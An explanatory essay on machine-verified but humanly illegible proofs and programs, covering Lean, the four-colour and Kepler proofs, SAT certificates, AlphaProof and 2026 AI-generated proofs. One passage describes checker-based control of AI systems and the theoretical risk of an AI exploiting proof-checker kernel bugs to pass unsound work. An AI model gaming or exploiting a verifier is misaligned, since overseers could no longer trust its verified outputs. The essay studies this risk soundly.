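# Proofs and programs that are verified but that nobody understands

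## What does it mean for an output to be verified but not understood?

A proof or program is verified when a computer has checked it against an exact statement of what it should establish or do. It is understood when somebody can follow it and explain why it works. For most of the history of mathematics the two went together, because the only way to check a proof was to read it. Since the four-colour theorem in 1976, computers have made it possible to verify a proof without understanding it. The largest case so far dates from November 2026, when the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and there is no paper, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A day later the Lean and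 Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and said they looked forward to the work that would explain its new ideas.

### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

Mathematicians write ordinary proofs in prose for one another and leave out whatever a trained reader can supply, whereas a formal proof includes every step. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition of a formal proof that David Hilbert arrived at about a century ago. The proof is a list of statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement must either be one of a fixed set of logical axioms or follow from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B", which together permit B. A reader can check that B follows by finding those two earlier lines and comparing symbols, without knowing what A and B are about.

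Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to publish in this style, and for anything beyond a toy example the list would be far too long to write by hand. Proof assistants make this style practical. These are programs in which people, and now AI systems, write and check formal proofs. Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL Light are two of the older ones. According to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. Its logic differs in detail from Hilbert's, but the principle is the same. Lean's users share Mathlib, a human-reviewed library of nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code. Anyone writing a new proof can cite those theorems instead of proving them again.

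Most of a proof assistant's code exists to help with writing proofs. Only a small part, the kernel, decides whether to accept a proof, so a bug elsewhere should at worst make a good proof harder to write. Because the kernel can have bugs too, Lean's developers recommend exporting a finished proof and running it through several independently written checkers, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. The developers hope that a mistake in one checker will be absent from the others.

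The kernel checks a proof against one exact formal statement, but that statement can itself be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The resulting statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as well-formed, though no proof of it will ever pass. A careless statement that happened to be true would be more troublesome, because a valid proof of the wrong claim would pass every check. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes the same distinction, noting that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody meant.

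Formal statements can be short even when their proofs are not. Sutherland (2026) reproduces the one for the Riemann hypothesis in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and it fits on a line. The hypothesis is that every complex number s at which the zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2, leaving aside s = 1 and the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

Program verification works the same way, except that the proof shows that a program meets a specification, which is a precise description of what the program must do. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a standard library for compressing data, in Lean and then proved it correct. The specification requires that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte), at any compression level, gives the original back. Testing could not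 cover every such input. But "verified" here means only that the program meets this specification. The specification does not limit the size of the compressed data, so a program that made every file larger could also satisfy it.

Checking can be far easier than finding. Whoever looks for a proof must choose at each step among a huge number of permitted moves, most of which lead nowhere. A checker meets only the moves that survived, and compares each with the rules. In September 2026 about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to settle a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years. Sutherland's log records that one independent checker went through the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and another in 3 minutes and 15 seconds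 on 64. Easier does not mean effortless. The exported proof unpacks to about 62 gigabytes, and Lean's own kernel, which runs on a single thread, was still working when the other two had finished. (It had accepted the proof by the next day.)

### A worked example: the average of two numbers

The gap between checking and understanding also shows up in a single line of code. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug in binary search, a basic method for looking things up in a sorted list. The program had appeared in a well-known textbook, and its author had proved it correct by hand and tested it, yet nobody noticed the bug for two decades. The bug was in the step that averages two whole numbers by adding them and dividing by two.

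The trouble is that computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. Eight bits can hold 0 to 255. Add 200 and 100 in eight bits and the true sum, 300, does not fit. The machine drops the overflow of 256 and keeps 44, and half of that is 22, where the right answer is 150. Microsoft's *On finding the average of two unsigned integers without overflow* (2022) collects several ways round this. One of them is:

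(x AND y) + ((x XOR y) >> 1)

AND and XOR compare two numbers digit by digit in binary. AND writes a 1 wherever both numbers have a 1, and XOR writes a 1 wherever exactly one does. The symbol ">> 1" shifts every digit one place to the right and discards the last, which halves the number and rounds down. The calculation for 13 and 6 runs as follows.

| Step | Binary | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1101 | 13 |
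| y | 0110 | 6 |
| x AND y | 0100 | 4 |
| x XOR y | 1011 | 11 |
| (x XOR y) >> 1 | 0101 | 5 |
| Sum of the AND and the shifted XOR | 1001 | 9 |

The average of 13 and 6 is 9.5, so 9 is right. For 200 and 100 the formula gives 64 + 86 = 150, which is also right.

Two examples prove little, but there are only 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of eight-bit numbers. A short program can try them all in an instant and compare each result with an average computed in a wider format, where nothing overflows. Every pair passes, which is a complete proof for eight-bit numbers. The person who runs the program doesn't need to know why AND and XOR give the average.

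Checking every input soon becomes impractical. With 32-bit numbers there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, roughly 18 billion billion, and a machine that tried a billion of them a second would need more than 580 years. Lean has a tool that can check such claims without trying each pair. It assumes that the claim fails for some input, and translates that assumption into a network of logic gates and then into one long logical formula. An outside program, called a SAT solver, searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, they are a counterexample to the original claim. If it finds none, it produces a certificate, a list of small logical steps showing that no such values exist. A checker that Lean's developers have proved sound then verifies the certificate. The user can be certain that the claim holds for every pair, but still doesn't know why.

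The reason is an identity:

x + y = 2(x AND y) + (x XOR y)

The two numbers can be added column by column in binary. Each column where both have a 1 contributes twice its value to the sum, and the total from these columns is 2(x AND y). Each column where only one has a 1 contributes its value once, and the total from these is x XOR y. Columns with two zeros contribute nothing, so x + y = 2(x AND y) + (x XOR y). For 13 and 6, this gives 2 × 4 + 11 = 19. Halving both sides turns the first term into x AND y, which is a whole number, so only the second term can need rounding, and the shift rounds it down.

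Anyone who has seen this argument knows more than the 65,536 tests could show. The argument doesn't depend on the number of bits, so it covers every width. It also shows how to change the formula. The Aggregate, a collection of such tricks, lists the companion fact that x + y also equals (x AND y) + (x OR y), where OR writes a 1 wherever at least one number has a 1. Combining the two facts gives a version that rounds up, (x OR y) − ((x XOR y) >> 1). For 13 and 6, it gives 15 − 5 = 10.

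The formula is in current use. In *match.pd*, Tkachov (2026) proposed that GCC, a widely used program that translates source code into machine instructions, automatically substitute it for an older, longer way of averaging. The patch passed Tkachov's tests, and its comment gave the identity so that later maintainers could see why the substitution was safe. The comment also said that the change cut five operations to three. A reviewer counted six and four, and asked for a correction if one was needed. The tests did not cover the comment, and usually only human readers check the explanations that accompany checked code.

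### Too long, no overview, no reason

People who call a proof or program incomprehensible can mean several things. Often they mean that it is too long. Reading the Riemann hypothesis proof at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, and nobody understands formal proof that quickly. The table of 65,536 averages has the same problem on a smaller scale, since every row is easy to understand but hardly anyone would read them all.

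A proof may also be readable line by line without giving the reader a view of the whole. A person could confirm any one step of the SAT solver's certificate, but the steps do not form lemmas or stages that a reader could name, so someone who read to the end would have trouble summarizing the argument. Philosophers discuss this as a question of "surveyability". *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (Lamberov, 2024) distinguishes local from global surveyability and adds a "mesoscopic" type, in which the reader grasps elementary steps in groups; the certificate offers only the local type.

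Finally, a reader may follow every step, keep the whole argument in view, and still not learn why the result is true. If the averaging example is limited to two-bit numbers, 0 to 3, only 16 pairs remain. Anyone can check them all on one sheet of paper, and the result is a complete proof that explains nothing. Mathematicians distinguish proofs that explain from proofs that only prove, as D'Alessandro discusses in *Explanation in Mathematics*, although what makes a proof explanatory is disputed and a few philosophers doubt that the idea is coherent. Gamburd quotes Henri Poincaré making a similar point, that understanding a theory requires knowing the reasons for taking a route as well as knowing that nothing blocks it.

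These three defects have different remedies. Cutting repetition may fix excessive length, and a good outline may supply an overview, but a proof that doesn't explain why its result is true may have to be replaced with a different one. From here on, a proof or program is legible if a competent person can, in a reasonable time, follow it and say why it works. Any one of the three defects is enough to make it illegible.

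None of them affects whether it is correct. An output that is both obscure and unchecked is much worse. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which, Xena reports, about 45% came with some Lean code. Three of the papers without it have since been retracted because of a sign error, which a valid formal proof of the same theorem would have ruled out. (Including some Lean code doesn't mean the theorem was verified, and in around 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main result.) Neural networks are also both obscure and unchecked. Nesterov's examples are programs that beat grandmasters at chess or tell cats from dogs using enormous tables of numbers that no one can interpret. They clearly work most of the time, but nobody has a formal specification of "cat" to verify them against.

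### Accepting work from an untrusted source

Checking matters for AI because it changes whom one has to trust. In the 1990s, Necula and Lee proposed "proof-carrying code" in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* as a way for the core of an operating system to safely run a program from an unknown supplier. The operating system publishes a safety policy, the supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it, and the system checks the proof before running the program. The system therefore doesn't have to trust the supplier to be honest or competent. They found that the main practical difficulty was generating the proofs.

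AI systems can now generate proofs in bulk, which makes the arrangement much more attractive. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want to apply it to AI itself. They argue that people could require even an inscrutable system to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends, and could validate the proof whatever the system's aims, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. The argument is sound as far as the proofs go, but people still have to write down what "safe" means, and the argument assumes a checker that cannot be fooled. Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", meaning that users should check them as if somebody had set out to deceive the software. Breitner has seen no genuine case of an AI system exploiting a kernel bug on its own initiative and considers the worry theoretical so far, but developers did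 find a run of kernel bugs in 2026.

Machine checking also removes the most pressing reason to read a proof. Careful reading used to be the main protection against error, and the understanding it produced was partly a by-product. Yu (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, fears that mathematicians will end up rubber-stamping lists of machine-made proofs, though there is still little evidence for this forecast. Soon after the Navier–Stokes proof appeared, Gamburd could find no public report that anyone had read its 166 pages in full, let alone the 616,000 lines of Lean behind them. But difficult texts often go unread for a few weeks, and Gamburd presumes that people could still read this one. Gamburd expects that there will soon be proofs no one could read in a lifetime, because AI developers reward their systems for passing the checker, which accepts a valid proof whether or not a person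 can follow it.

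## How did unreadable proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture come to be accepted?

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to fill in any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie suggested it in 1852 after colouring a map of the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with about 1,200 hours of computer time, but many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. The doubts lasted for nearly thirty years, during which another team found a simpler proof of the same kind and Georges Gonthier turned it into a formal one.

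### Kempe's short proof and its mistake

Mathematicians usually replace each region of the map with a point, called a vertex, and draw an edge between two vertices when their regions share a border. The number of edges at a vertex is its degree. Adding edges never makes colouring easier, so they only need to prove the theorem for triangulations, in which every area between the edges, including the one outside, has three sides.

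Suppose a triangulation has V vertices, E edges and F areas. Euler's formula says that V − E + F = 2. Each area has three edges and each edge borders two areas, so 3F = 2E. Putting F = 2E/3 into Euler's formula gives E = 3V − 6. Since every edge has two ends, the degrees of all the vertices add up to 2E, which is 6V − 12. Now give each vertex a score of 6 minus its degree. The scores add up to

6V − (6V − 12) = 12.

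The total is positive, so at least one vertex has a positive score, which means its degree is five or less. This limit cannot be lowered, because in the icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, all twelve vertices have degree five and each contributes exactly 1 to the total.

*Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) describes how Alfred Kempe, a barrister, built a proof on this fact in 1879. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. Removing a vertex of degree five or less would leave a smaller map, which four colours would be enough for. If he could always put the vertex back and find a colour for it, four colours would also be enough for the whole map, so no map could need five.

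A vertex with three neighbours or fewer can always be coloured, because at least one of the four colours is free. With four neighbours, all four colours may be in use, say red to the north, blue to the east, green to the south and yellow to the west. The northern neighbour and every vertex that can be reached from it by stepping only on red and green vertices form what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain leaves a valid colouring, since any vertex outside the chain but adjacent to it is blue or yellow.

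If the chain does not include the southern neighbour, the swap turns the northern one green and frees red for the missing vertex. If it does, a path of red and green vertices runs from the northern neighbour to the southern one. Together with the missing vertex, this path forms a closed loop that separates the eastern neighbour from the western one. A blue and yellow chain from the eastern neighbour cannot cross the loop, so it never reaches the western one. Swapping the colours in that chain turns the eastern neighbour yellow and frees blue.

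This argument is correct, and every later proof uses it. Kempe went wrong at degree five. In the hard case, the neighbours A to E, in clockwise order, are red, blue, red, green and yellow. If no blue and green chain links B to D, or no blue and yellow chain links B to E, a swap frees blue. If both chains exist, the one from B to D separates C from E, so Kempe could swap the colours on C's red and yellow chain and turn C yellow. The chain from B to E separates A from D, so he could swap the colours on A's red and green chain and turn A green. Kempe concluded that after both swaps no neighbour would be red.

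Each swap is valid alone, but the two fences can cross at a blue vertex. A yellow vertex in C's chain may then lie next to a green vertex in A's chain, and making both swaps turns both vertices red. Kempe's proof was short and readable, yet nobody noticed the mistake until P. J. Heawood pointed it out in 1890, eleven years after publication. Heawood kept enough of the argument to prove that five colours always suffice.

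### How one bad case became 1,482 good ones

Mathematicians kept Kempe's plan despite the mistake. He had listed small arrangements, or configurations, at least one of which must occur in every map: a vertex of degree two, three, four or five. Such a list is an *unavoidable set*. He had also tried to show that each configuration is *reducible*, meaning that any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to it, if necessary after some swaps. A reducible configuration cannot occur in a smallest counterexample, so an unavoidable set containing only reducible configurations would prove the theorem. Nobody could show that the vertex of degree five was reducible, and later mathematicians set out to replace it with larger configurations.

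To show that a set is unavoidable, they came to use a method called discharging, which Heinrich Heesch invented. Wilson illustrates it with a result that Paul Wernicke proved in 1904: if every vertex has degree at least five, then some vertex of degree five has a neighbour of degree five or six. Each vertex is given an electric charge of 6 minus its degree, which makes the total charge on the map 12. Suppose that Wernicke's result is false. Every neighbour of a degree-five vertex then has degree seven or more, and so a negative charge. Each degree-five vertex starts with a charge of 1 and gives a fifth to each of its five neighbours, which leaves it with none. A vertex of degree seven starts at −1, so it would need at least six degree-five neighbours to become positive. But if six of its seven neighbours had degree five, two of them would be next to each other, which the assumption forbids.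 Vertices of higher degree are even further from becoming positive. So no vertex has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible.

Showing that a configuration is reducible involves checking the colourings of the ring of vertices around it. In 1913 G. D. Birkhoff studied a diamond of four vertices, all of degree five, surrounded by a ring of six. There are essentially 31 ways to colour the ring. Sixteen of them extend to the diamond directly, and the other 15 do so after suitable colour swaps. A person can check 31 cases, but the number of ring colourings roughly triples with each extra vertex, and a ring of 14 has 199,291.

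E. F. Moore constructed a map showing that any unavoidable set of reducible configurations must include one with a ring of at least 12, which means considering at least 22,144 colourings. Wilson thinks a proof along these lines that people could check by hand is almost certainly unattainable. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto seemed to have found a way round the difficulty. He argued that the whole theorem would follow if one particular configuration with a ring of 14 was reducible in the right way, but a 26-hour computer run showed that it wasn't.

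Appel and Haken adjusted their discharging rules until they produced a set of configurations they could handle. When a configuration took too long to test, they replaced it with others, so the proof did not depend on any one configuration. By Wilson's count, they ended with 487 rules. They examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods of positively charged regions by hand and used computers to test about 2,000 configurations. They estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take one person five years of full-time work. The preprint of July 1976 listed 1,936 configurations. The paper published in 1977 has 1,482, because they had noticed repeats and cases where one configuration contained another, and they later reduced the number to 1,405.

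Appel's daughter Laurel checked the 700 pages that Appel and Haken had worked out by hand and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and repairing the rest took five days. Haken took this as evidence that the proof was robust, since a faulty configuration could always be replaced by another. His argument is reasonable, and the record since then supports it. The only errors found have been one that took Haken two weeks to fix, a drawing error and some misprints. But the argument was about whether errors could be repaired, so it did little to help readers see for themselves that the theorem was true.

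The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* sent Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem to two referees who knew its methods from their own work. Frank Allaire, who had been close to a proof of his own, checked the reducibility part, and Jean Mayer went through the discharging with Appel step by step. Other mathematicians were less enthusiastic. When Haken presented the proof in Toronto in the summer of 1976, one witness expected an ovation but heard polite applause. Listeners worried that the printouts might contain an error. The head of one department would not let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students, on the grounds that their "totally inappropriate means" would discourage anyone from looking for a decent proof. Philosophers soon began to argue about whether it was a proof at all. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that it did not explain why the theorem is true and made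 the result look like a "monstrous coincidence".

### A proof written for a computer to read

Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, thought that relying on a computer might be a necessary evil. They were more troubled by the part of the earlier proof that people were supposed to check by hand, which was so complicated and tedious that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. In 1993 they tried to read the proof but soon gave up and decided it would be easier, and more fun, to make their own.

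It took them a year. Their unavoidable set has 633 configurations, and they needed only 32 discharging rules. (They put Appel and Haken's number of rules at "300+", which is hard to reconcile with Wilson's 487 unless the two counted differently.) They also used a computer to check the discharging argument, the longest part of which ran to about 13,000 lines. A person could check any one line but not, realistically, all of them, so the team wrote them in a form that a program could read. On a workstation of the time, the reducibility check took about three hours and the 13,000 lines about 20 minutes. They published the programs and the data so that anyone could repeat the check or write a different program to do it.

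The first seven rules follow a system, but the team found the other 25 by trial and error, and the paper says they "have no particular plan or pattern". The paper also raises a problem that has recurred in machine-checked work ever since. The computer read the 633 configurations from a file, while human readers saw drawings in an appendix, and somebody had to make sure that the two matched. The team defined the set as whatever was in the file and treated the drawings as illustrations. One lemma depended on inspecting the drawings, so they added a check of that lemma to the programs.

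Sceptics could still doubt the programs until 2004, when Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq (now Rocq). It followed Robertson and colleagues' approach and ran to some 60,000 lines. The calculations are part of the formal proof, so nobody has to trust a separate program. In *The Four Colour Theorem* (2008), Gonthier explains that he had to replace drawn maps with a purely combinatorial description. This let him avoid using the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed loop has an inside and an outside. Kempe's argument for degree four relies on the picture for this fact. Gonthier found that the new description greatly simplified the proof. According to him, people need to review only the statement of the theorem, and Coq checks the other 99.8% of the text.

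After that there was no serious reason to doubt the theorem, but Stewart's complaint still stood. *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*, written in 1998 by Thomas, had said that the theorem was still not fully understood, even though he was one of the four people who had found the simpler proof. Formalizing that proof did not make its 633 configurations or its 25 patternless rules any less arbitrary.

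### The new proof of 2026

All these proofs show that a triangulation contains at least one reducible configuration, or else a short loop of edges that allows a similar reduction (an "obstructing cycle"). *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations and Near-Linear Time Coloring* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proves that every triangulation contains many such reductions, none touching another, and that their number grows in proportion to the size of the map. Nobody had previously shown that there must be more than one.

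The older method finds reducible configurations where some positive charge is left over. But the total charge is only 12 however large the map is, and a map with a million vertices may have degree six at all but twelve of them. The new proof also finds reductions in these flat stretches, which requires a reducible configuration made up only of degree-six vertices. Philip Franklin found one in 1922, but it is reducible only in a weaker sense, in which one first shrinks part of the configuration and then considers only the ring colourings that can still arise. The new method requires D-reducibility, which means that swaps can repair every colouring of the ring. The team found a larger flat configuration with this property.

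Using only D-reducible configurations makes the list longer. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, had already proved the four-colour theorem this way, with 2,822 configurations. (Wilson's survey gives 2,832, but Steinberger's abstract and the 2026 paper both give 2,822.) The new proof reuses Steinberger's discharging rules and configurations and adds more than 5,000 other configurations.

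| Proof | Configurations | Discharging rules | Largest ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken | 1,482 | 487 | 14 |
| Robertson and colleagues | 633 | 32 | 14 |
| Steinberger | 2,822 | 42 | 16 |
| Inoue and colleagues | 8,202 | 42 | 18 |

The practical gain is a faster way to colour maps. The 1997 method removes one configuration, colours the rest of the map and puts the configuration back. Each round takes time proportional to the size of the map, so the total time for n regions grows like n². The new method removes a fixed fraction of the map at once, colours the smaller map in the same way, and then puts all the configurations back. Many of them then have rings whose colours do not yet extend inwards. A simple version of the method fixes this with random swaps across the whole map. It pairs up the four colours in one of three ways and tosses a coin for each Kempe chain to decide whether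 to swap its colours. At most 18 chains meet any one ring, so a random round has at least a 1 in 3 × 2¹⁸ chance, or about 1 in 790,000, of bringing a given configuration closer to being colourable. No configuration needs more than 25 such improvements. The chance of an improvement does not shrink as the map grows, so the number of rounds rises only with the logarithm of n. A refinement replaces the coin tosses with choices that are guaranteed to help enough configurations each time.

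That gives a running time proportional to n log n. A follow-up by the same six people, dated 30 October, *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (2026), uses better data structures to reduce the running time to one proportional to n, which is the best possible. Carsten Thomassen, one of the six, says in Nield (2026), *A Famous 174-Year-Old Math Problem Just Got Its Fastest Possible Solution*, that a map with ten times as many regions now takes about ten times as long, instead of about 100 times as long. The result describes how the time grows. With guarantees as weak as 1 in 790,000, it does not by itself show that the method is quick on ordinary maps.

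People have learned from this proof that reductions are available almost everywhere in a map, not only near its few points of positive charge. Yet it depends on computers more heavily than its predecessors did. Several of its lemmas are statements that a certain C++ program produces a certain output from a given input. The programs sort more than 2¹⁰⁰ possible neighbourhoods into few enough groups to check, and the whole run takes a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores. Nobody needs to look at the 8,202 configurations. Inoue and colleagues defend this by saying that they used a computer only where the code was easier to understand than a case analysis by hand, and they wrote the rest for people to read.

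The stronger theorem of 2026 has no formal proof. The team argues that one would require a formal account of C++ and its libraries, because the calculation is too large for a less efficient language. Gonthier avoided this problem by writing his calculations in Coq itself, but his were far smaller. The team did ask Google's Gemini to compare the code with the written algorithms, while noting that this guaranteed nothing. The four-colour theorem has been formally verified since 2004, but trust in the stronger theorem still depends on readers who study the algorithms and rerun the programs.

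### Kepler's conjecture and the referees who gave up

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills a larger fraction of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74.05%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the conjecture in 1998, following a strategy that László Fejes Tóth had outlined decades earlier.

A packing has infinitely many balls, so the proof first reduces the problem to clusters around a single ball. Any packing that beat the bound would have to contain a cluster that scores too high on a suitable measure of density. Hales represented each such cluster by a graph, with a vertex for every ball close to the central one and an edge between any two of these that are close to each other. Only finitely many graphs could come from a counterexample, and a program listed them. But each graph still represents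 infinitely many clusters, because the balls can shift a little without changing it. So for each graph Hales wrote down linear inequalities that all its clusters must satisfy, and a computer found the highest score they allow by solving a linear program. If that score is too low for a counterexample, the graph is ruled out. Otherwise, the case has to be split further. The linear inequalities depend on hundreds of nonlinear ones about distances, angles and volumes, which a program proved by dividing the range of possible values into small boxes and bounding the quantities in each box.

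*A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the proof as a long mathematical text and three major pieces of code. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees. After several years, they reported that they were "99% certain" it was correct, but that they could not certify all the computer calculations and had run out of energy to continue. The referees of the four-colour proof had been able to finish, but ordinary refereeing did not reach a verdict on the Kepler proof, and its full text did not appear until 2006.

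By then Hales had decided to settle the matter with a formal proof, and in January 2003 he announced a project to produce one, called Flyspeck (an expansion of the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler"). According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), a conference in Hanoi in 2009 turned the project into a large international collaboration. The main part of the proof, written in the proof assistant HOL Light, shows that the conjecture follows from three claims that need heavy computation: that the list of graphs is complete, that the linear programs rule all of them out, and that the nonlinear inequalities hold. A single processor can check this part in about five hours. The team also proved the three claims, using another proof assistant, Isabelle, for the list of graphs. Hales had hoped to do everything in one system. With two, somebody has to make sure that the statement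 proved in Isabelle is the same one used in HOL Light.

The team finished in August 2014, after more than eleven years, and the journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* published the proof in 2017. Formalization exposed many small errors in the written argument, but none that overturned the result. Tobias Nipkow and his colleagues confirmed that Hales's original list of 5,128 graphs was complete, and found that 2,771 would have been enough. Hales also rewrote the mathematical text for the formalization and published it as a book in 2012. The proof is now better written than the one the referees had struggled with, though most of its steps are still calculations that nobody will ever follow by eye.

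### Two hundred terabytes of cases

Both proofs contain a good deal of mathematics that a person can read, but the proof in Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, contains little. Ronald Graham had offered a prize for settling whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5.

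The answer is no. The numbers up to 7,824 can be divided in this way, and anyone given such a division can check it, but no division works once 7,825 is included. To prove this, Heule and colleagues gave each number a variable that is true if the number belongs to one group and false if it belongs to the other. Each triple then adds two conditions, that its three variables are not all true and that they are not all false. A SAT solver, the kind of program that searched for counterexamples to the averaging formula, has to show that no assignment of values meets all the conditions. There are far too many assignments to try, so they used one set of methods to split the problem into about a million cases and another to refute each case. This took about two days on 800 processor cores.

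The solver's record of its steps was almost 200 terabytes. The team used a program to check all of it, then released a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof. They did this without waiting for referees to object that nobody could read the proof. By 2016, specialists in this field expected every answer of "no solution" to come with a checkable certificate.

*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the work with a checker that had itself been formally verified. Generating the proof again took 508 days of processor time. Checking the million cases took 2,608 days, about five times as long, and confirming that the cases covered every possibility took only 12 minutes. This establishes the theorem provided that the formula given to the solver correctly expresses Graham's question, which a person can confirm by reading the short description of how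 the triples become conditions. The rest of the proof, which runs to terabytes, has no more discernible structure than the certificate for the averaging formula, and it doesn't explain why the limit is 7,825 rather than some other number.

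## What have AI systems proved that people cannot yet follow?

In the four-colour and Kepler proofs, people devised the argument and computers worked through the cases. AI systems now devise the argument as well. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing its proofs directly in Lean. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) credits AlphaProof with pioneering this technique.

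### AlphaProof and an Olympiad problem

A Lean user builds a proof by typing commands called tactics. At each point Lean displays the goals, the statements left to prove. A tactic either finishes a goal or replaces it with others, ideally simpler ones, and Lean rejects any tactic that does not apply. AlphaProof treats this as a single-player game. A neural network takes the current goal, suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search program tries the most promising suggestions, passes the new goals back to the network, and continues until no goals are left. If a tactic splits a goal in two, the search has to prove both.

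The network improves by practice. DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made the network more likely to suggest the tactics in it. A mistranslated problem did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise on the wrong statement. For very hard problems, AlphaProof also generated many variations and trained on those. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for a solution, far longer than contestants get. One of the three problems it solved was the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. DeepMind described the method in *Nature* in 2025.

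The solutions are correct but hard to read. One problem asks for which real numbers α the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even whole numbers. To prove that no other number works, AlphaProof's solution begins with this fragment:

`(L 2 two_pos).rec λl Y=>?_`

| Piece | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The assumption that the sum is a multiple of n for every positive n |
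| L 2 two_pos | That assumption for n = 2, with Mathlib's proof that 2 is positive |
| .rec | Unpack "a multiple of 2" into "2 times some whole number" |
| λl Y | Call that whole number l, and call the resulting equation Y |
| ?_ | The rest of the proof goes here |

A person would write: "Taking n = 2 shows that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ is even, so call it 2l." The solution goes on to claim that

⌊(n + 1)α⌋ = ⌊α⌋ + 2n(l − ⌊α⌋)

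for every n. Induction proves this. Once the earlier terms are known, rounding leaves only two possible values for the next one. They differ by 1, so only one of them can make the new sum a multiple of n + 1. Dividing both sides of the claim by n and letting n grow gives α = 2(l − ⌊α⌋), which is an even whole number. The argument is short and explains its result. Only the notation gets in the way, and the English comments in the published version are enough to make it legible.

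### Navier–Stokes, 722 papers and Fermat's Last Theorem

In May 2026, Castelvecchi put the limit for AI proofs at three or four pages. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind thought the company's internal models might soon reach ten pages, but said a hundred was beyond them. On 8 September, OpenAI announced its 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. OpenAI's proof shows that it can if a suitable smooth external force acts on the fluid. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress with Levent Alpöge hours before the announcement. Their work was based on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Specialists could therefore place such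 a result in an existing line of research.

OpenAI's written proof may not be the one Lean checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. Both proofs can still be correct, but the Lean code then verifies only the theorem, and the 166-page written proof has to be checked by hand.

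OpenAI then released 722 papers on 6 October, though *Quanta Magazine*, which Torres cites, counts 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Both figures can be right if many results come with more than one paper. Kevin Buzzard, the Imperial College mathematician who writes Xena, says "around 45%" of the papers have Lean code, which would be about 325, but he also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, which is 40% of 722. Some papers may share a theorem, or the percentage may be a loose estimate. By either figure, most of the papers have no Lean code.

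The share with a formal proof of the main result is even lower. The code for 38 or so of the theorems never states the paper's main claim. Excluding those leaves about 250, or roughly a third of the papers. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard had no reason to think the remaining code would fail the usual tests, but as of mid-November nobody had run those tests systematically.

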